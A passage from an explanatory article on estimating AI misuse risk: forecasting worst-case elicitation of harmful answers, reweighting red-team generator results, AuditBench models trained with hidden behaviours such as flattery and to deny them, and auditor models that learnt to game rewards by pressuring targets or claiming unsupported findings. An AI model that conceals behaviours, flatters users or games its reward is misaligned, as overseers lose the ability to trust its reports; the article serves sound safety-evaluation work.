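Converting back to a probability gives −log pₙ = e^(−b/a) × n^(−1/a), a power law, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log pₙ by the same factor.

Suppose the most effective prompt in 100 works one time in a million, and the most effective in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues as follows.

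| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking in various ways how to make it. They used small samples of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk in larger samples. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, according to Anthropic.

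Some of the other forecasts were far off. Across all sample sizes, the tail method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

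Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, a value that a tester can read directly from the model. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled complete responses and looked for a keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right three quarters of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. This kind of test is closer to real use but needs many more responses per prompt.

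The forecasts also depend on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as later prompts. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Their prompts about dangerous substances came from a language model, so those forecasts apply to further prompts from that model. A developer who wants to forecast risk from users needs a sample of users' messages, perhaps from a trial release.

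### From a generator's success rate to a failure rate

A trained generator departs from this assumption deliberately, because its purpose is to write prompts that work. Let q(x) be the probability that the generator writes the prompt x, let d(x) be the share of real traffic that consists of x, and let p(x) be its elicitation probability. Then

generator's success rate = Σ q(x) p(x),

failure rate in deployment = Σ d(x) p(x).

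A generator's success rate can differ greatly from the failure rate for users. In the earlier example with three prompts, suppose that 2% of user prompts are the request to repeat "over the lazy dog", 6% are the start of the sentence about the fox, and the rest are the weather question. A generator that samples from the posterior succeeds on 65% of attempts, while the failure rate for users is 4.8%. A generator trained with more weight on success reaches 90%, but the rate for users stays the same.

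In principle, a tester can correct for the difference by reweighting, also known as importance sampling. This means multiplying each result by d(x)/q(x), so that prompts the generator writes too often count for less:

failure rate in deployment = average of [d(x)/q(x)] × p(x) over the generator's prompts.

If a generator trained with Li and colleagues' Bayesian objective matches the posterior exactly and its prior is real traffic, q(x) equals d(x)p(x) divided by the failure rate. The weighted result for every prompt it writes is then the failure rate, 4.8%, so a single prompt would be enough to estimate the risk.

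A narrow generator loses this advantage. At β = 0.1, the generator in the example produces repetition requests 99.2% of the time and the start of the sentence 0.8% of the time. If a tester draws 25 prompts, there is an 81% chance that all of them are repetition requests, which gives an estimate of 1.8% instead of the true 4.8%. If one of the 25 is the start of the sentence, its large weight raises the estimate to about 16%. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate will usually be too low. If the generator never produces the start of the sentence, reweighting cannot recover the missing failures.

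Reweighting also requires a reliable value for d(x). Almost every long message is unique, so a developer can't estimate its probability by counting and would need a language model trained on real traffic. Small errors add up over a long prompt, so if the estimated log-probability is off by 0.1 per token in the same direction, a 100-token prompt gets a weight that is wrong by a factor of about 22,000. Broad categories of messages, like those of Rahn and colleagues, are more practical, but only if the test prompts in each category resemble the ones users send.

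Deliberate attackers may have no stable d(x), because they switch to whatever works. Their success rate depends on their skill, their access and the number of attempts they can make before someone notices. Damianakis and Psounis gave their attacker knowledge of the user's task and hundreds of attempts per scenario, and they state that their success rates don't estimate the risk in real use or set an upper limit on what other attackers could achieve. Wallace and colleagues note that one of their tests overstates real attackers' success because it leaves out the safeguards around the model. GPT-Red's 84% therefore shows that GPT-5.1 was vulnerable in most scenarios, but not that most real attacks on it would have succeeded.

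### Tests with planted behaviours

In ordinary testing, nobody knows what a generator has missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by training specific hidden behaviours into models and checking whether an auditor finds them. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* to do this, with 14 behaviours such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using two methods of different strength.

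The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. The three tools that had another model write varied prompts raised its success rate to between 52% and 58%. One had the target continue raw text, another had it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the opening words of its response. When the auditor had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it succeeded in only about 35% of runs, no better than with ordinary chat. The gain therefore came from the varied prompts, although the tools also returned more responses to read.

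The best tool raised success to more than 80% on models trained on documents, but the gains were modest on models trained on conversations and largely disappeared when the researchers used the stronger method to suppress confessions. The tools helped least on the targets that were hardest to audit, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find behaviours that a capable model conceals.

Much of what an auditor finds also evidently depends on the scenarios it starts from. Giving the agent results from Petri, an auditing system that expands short instructions into full conversations, slightly lowered the agent's overall success rate. But the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. The number of runs in which it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

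A prompt that elicits a behaviour is also useless if nobody recognises what it reveals. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence but did not help the auditing agent, because it used them too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or did not draw the right conclusion. Counting only the prompts that elicit a behaviour would therefore overstate how well an audit works.

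### Training auditors without rewarding false alarms

An auditor with ten guesses can make nine wrong ones without penalty, but in real use, false alarms waste developers' time and can hide a real issue. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem when they trained auditors at Anthropic.

In the first version, Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated production models and received more reward for more concerning findings. In the second, the targets had hidden behaviours written into their system prompts, and the auditor received an all-or-nothing reward. The auditors learnt to exploit both rewards, either by manipulating or pressuring the target to produce alarming findings or by stating conclusions that their investigations had not established.

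Rosu and Wang then based the reward on a comparison, in which a judge reads two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and decides which is better. This probably helps because an auditor no longer gains anything from a scenario that would look alarming whoever investigated it. In the most successful version, half of each training batch were targets with no planted behaviour, so an auditor that always reported a problem would often be wrong.

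The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. Its score for avoiding false positives was 99.6. The realism of its scenarios rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about level with Opus 4.6, although no part of the reward targeted realism separately. It also performed well on *AuditBench*, which differs from the auditor's training setup because the behaviours are trained into the targets instead of given as instructions, and the agent uses different software.

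Training narrowed the auditor's approach, as it does for prompt generators. The best version came to rely on controlled experiments, varying one feature of a scenario at a time and comparing the responses. Controlled experiments suit auditing, but a single approach may miss behaviours that appear only under other conditions. Auditors trained against several families of target models used a wider range of approaches.

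### When a generator finds nothing

A failed search puts a precise limit on the attack success rate only for the distribution that the prompts came from. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 independent prompts from a finished generator, takes one response to each, and the judge finds no successful attacks. With 95% confidence, the generator's success rate is below about 0.03%. That limit is useful, but a service that received 100 million such prompts a day could still have up to 30,000 successful attacks daily.

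The limit applies to real users only if the generator writes every relevant prompt often enough. If no prompt is more than K times as common among users as in the generator's output, the failure rate in deployment is at most K times the generator's success rate. With K = 1,000, the limit in the example rises to 30%, which is too high to be reassuring. For most generators K is unknown and probably very large, because many of the ordinary messages people send almost never appear in the generator's output.

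Elicitation probabilities can make a null result more informative. If the most effective of 10,000 prompts elicits the behaviour one time in a billion, and the upper tail is rising slowly, the behaviour is probably far from appearing under that generator. If the best prompt elicits it one time in 200, the behaviour is close to appearing. A tester who counts only complete successes would see none in the first case and might well see none in the second.

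Testing an audit on planted behaviours shows how much it should reassure a developer when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of such behaviours, the best overall rate in *AuditBench*, finding nothing lowers the chance from 10% to 4.5%. With a detection rate of 90%, the chance falls to 1.1%. The planted behaviours need to be about as rare and as well hidden as the one in question, because a high detection rate on easy cases would give false confidence.

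The tester can also check whether the generator finds the behaviour in an easier version of the same target, such as one with weaker safety training. If the generator fails there too, it or the judge may be at fault, and the null result is weak evidence about the original. If it succeeds on the easier version but fails on the original after a comparable effort, the safety training has at least made the behaviour harder for that generator to elicit. A different generator, or a person with a new idea, might still elicit it on the first try.
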